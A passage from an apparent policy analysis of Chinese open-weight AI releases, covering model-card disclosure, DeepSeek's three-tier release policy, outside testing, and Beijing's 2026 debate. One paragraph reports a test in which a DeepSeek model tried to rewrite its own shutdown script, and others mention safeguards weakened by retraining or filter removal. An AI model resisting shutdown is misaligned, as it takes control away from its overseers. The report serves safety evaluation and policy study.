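The model card is the most useful place for a safety result, because people see it when they download the model. But companies write model cards mainly to help people run the model and convince them it is good. A technical report has more room for safety results, but many people who download a model will never open its report.

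The pace of competition also encourages companies to publish before the safety section is ready. White counted five major open releases during an eight-day visit to China in April 2026 and the days before it. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B came out two days after Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. A developer that waits three weeks to finish its tests may get little attention for its model.

A developer can disclose a lot about a model but little about its safety, or the reverse. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes an unusually frank passage from the supplement to DeepSeek's *Nature* paper, in which DeepSeek wrote that some of the web pages it used to train V3's base model contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. This is useful to anyone studying where V3's abilities came from, but it doesn't help a school decide whether the model is safe for its pupils.

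DeepSeek's new risk policy could improve its model cards if the company gives enough detail. According to ChinaTechNews, future cards must state which risks the company evaluated and why it published the model. A statement such as "We assessed cyber risk and judged it acceptable" might satisfy the policy, but SemiAnalysis would class it as a claim without figures.

### Can outside testing replace disclosure?

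Supporters of open weights argue that anyone can test a model they can download, so the public depends less on what the developer chooses to publish. DeepSeek makes this argument in its policy and also claims that openness speeds up research and economic innovation. It adds that security teams can run open models on their own machines, and that other developers can build safety tools for them.

Open weights have advantages for testers. A closed model may change overnight, and its developer can block an account that sends thousands of harmful requests. With downloaded weights, a second laboratory can run the same test on exactly the same model. A hospital can also test the model on its own patient records without sending them to the developer. Chan (2026), in *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI*, describes this control over the model as a large part of the appeal of Chinese models,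 along with their low price.

Open weights let outsiders test a model without its provider's filters. In a recent Concordia AI test, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 12% of the time with the filters on and 40% of the time without them, ChinaTechNews reports. If the model had been closed, outsiders could have measured only the lower rate.

But the hardware required limits outside testing. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to The Wire China (2026), and at one byte each they would need 2.8 terabytes of memory. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, estimates that running the most capable open models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware. Only a fairly small number of well-funded organisations can therefore test them, and these organisations naturally choose famous models. Most of the small variants in SemiAnalysis's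 count will probably never get a careful outside test.

Timing is a more serious objection, since outside testers usually get the weights only when everyone else does. Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models come with "no undo button". On this view, the developer has to test the model before publishing the weights, however many outsiders test it later.

Well-meaning users can also weaken a released model's safeguards by accident, according to research cited by Özcan and colleagues. For example, a travel company might retrain a model on its booking records, and the new version might answer dangerous questions that the original refused. Standard evaluations often miss such changes, so even an excellent safety report on the original model may not apply to the version people use.

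A developer can also leave dangerous information out of the training data, as Webster notes, and removing a filter or a refusal does not put that information back. An attacker could still add it through retraining, but would have to find it first. Webster also argues that the model is only part of the threat. Before Anthropic announced the alarming hacking abilities of its model Mythos, a team of skilled security experts had worked with it, using a great deal of computing power. A criminal who downloads an equally capable model lacks that expertise and computing power, though models that can carry out whole attacks on their own reduce the need for expertise.

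Hall (2026), in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, argues that the growing popularity of Chinese open models highlights the limits of safeguards that developers control. If an American model refuses to help with an attack, the attacker can try a Chinese one that is a few months behind, so keeping a model closed doesn't prevent misuse by itself.

### Tying openness to demonstrated safety

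Özcan and colleagues propose a compromise in which developers publish the weights of an advanced model only when there is credible evidence that they can control the risks. Less dangerous models could stay fully open. They point out that no common standard exists, so one company can release, with hardly any evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous to publish.

Of the nine companies, DeepSeek has come closest to this proposal. Its policy assigns each model to one of three tiers for each of the four risks the policy covers.

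| Tier | The model's ability in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | Analysis against DeepSeek's red lines, measures to reduce the risk, and approval by its ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | Committee approval and a documented safety margin below the red lines |

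The separate ratings make sense because a model with mediocre overall scores may still excel at one dangerous task. If the remaining risk is too high, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网.

The comparison with existing models is a weaker part of the design. If a competitor carelessly published a model that was very good at hacking, a slightly weaker DeepSeek model would be rated L1 for hacking instead of L2, although it would be no safer. DeepSeek could reasonably answer that criminals would use the competitor's model anyway. But if every company reasoned this way, the least careful developer would set the standard for all of them. A second model can also add to the danger if it is cheaper to run or harder to detect.

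The proposal also depends on who has to see the evidence. DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, and ChinaTechNews notes that the company does not commit to publishing the full analysis of its safety margins. DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and teams such as legal, safety and product, and can invite outside experts. The company also requires evaluators to be independent of the people who manage releases. This structure is reasonable, but a committee of insiders may find it hard to stop a launch that the whole company has worked towards. For similar reasons, 刘 doubts that AI companies will always keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit.

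DeepSeek could keep the dangerous details private and still publish much more than an approval. It could give the model's tier in each risk area, the tests it ran without filters, and the scores that would have stopped the release. Outsiders could then repeat some of the tests on the published weights, which they can't do for a closed model.

### The Chinese debate in 2026

Chinese officials, led by the Ministry of Commerce, began closed-door talks in June with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limits on advanced models, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. The strictest option would effectively end open release for those models, because a file that anyone in China can download will soon reach servers abroad.

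A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments from Stanford University, wrote that the officials' discussion might come from concern about AI safety or from worry about technology leaking abroad. A government worried about misuse might want companies to publish more test results, while one worried about leaks might prefer that they publish less about their models.

Some researchers expected safety to become the stronger motive. Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego told Shen (2026) in July that China might conclude, as the United States had, that the most capable models are too dangerous to release, "especially in open form".

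On 17 July, the day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, President Xi Jinping urged his audience at the World AI Conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open ...", The Wire China reports. In the same speech, he called for AI to always remain under human control, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*.

In Webster's view, Beijing supports open models but has not decided how to balance them against control. Webster argues that some observers misread Xi's first remark as a settled endorsement of open weights. Xi paired openness with security, as Chinese policy has done for years, and his phrase about open source goes back to a national AI plan from 2017, before large language models.

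Webster doubts that Chinese officials fear dissidents using open models, because the government already watches the internet closely. A serious cyberattack or a demonstration that a model can help make a pathogen seems more likely to alarm them enough to change policy. Even then, they could require specific safeguards instead of imposing a ban. Chinese models are also some months behind American ones, so officials may expect the worst surprises to happen in the United States first. This plausibly explains why Beijing has waited, but waiting is risky if a dangerous ability goes unnoticed until the weights are public.

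ChinaTalk describes three ways China might handle a model as capable as Mythos. The developer could release it with minimal intervention, the government could give ministries and trusted companies access first, or the model could stay secret inside laboratories and ministries. Outsiders could test the weights soon after launch only in the first case.

On 30 September, Concordia AI published "China is open-sourcing its best AI models. Is that safe?", an analysis of how China weighs the risks and benefits. A month later, its brief on China's new AI export controls described them as "not the end of open weight". Later releases support that reading. Tencent published the weights of Hy4 in November, and Alibaba published those of a smaller model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, in early December, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). These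 releases don't show how officials would treat a Chinese model at the level of Mythos.

Open release gives China influence abroad, so Beijing has a reason to avoid a general ban. Downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones in 2025, and Singapore's national AI programme built a model on Qwen, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*. Tiered rules would let China keep most of this influence while restricting a few models. But controls on who may receive a model would not by themselves make its developer publish safety tests.

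### Delayed weights and closed flagships

Z.AI is the only one of the nine companies known to have delayed releasing a flagship model's weights for announced safety checks, which it did with GLM-5.3. DeepSeek's policy now requires it to consider a similar step, a phased rollout, for L2 models, but the company published the policy only on 3 December.

Other companies have delayed releasing weights until after launch without connecting the delay to safety. Tencent released Hy4's weights 16 days after launch, and MiniMax has given no date for M4's. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) notes that Moonshot launched Kimi K3 with a promise to release the weights later. British and American testers published an assessment in the interval, so even a delay for other reasons can help if someone tests the model in the meantime.

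Alibaba has gone furthest towards closed flagships, but not steadily. It kept the most powerful Qwen3.6 model on its own service, published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, and then kept Qwen4-Max closed. Webster thinks the Qwen3.6 decision was probably commercial, since Alibaba has a large cloud business and earns more when customers use its servers. With Qwen3.8-Max, it instead sought a share of the revenue of outside companies that host the model.

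Moonshot may face similar pressure. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* reports that Moonshot technicians said the research team preferred open models, while the marketing team wanted the stronger revenue from closed ones. ByteDance has opened some of its models.

Keeping the weights of their flagship models closed would give the companies more control over misuse but make independent testing harder. Outsiders have neither the weights of Qwen4-Max nor published safety scores from Alibaba, so they have to test the hosted service and can't tell how much of its behaviour comes from filters rather than the model.
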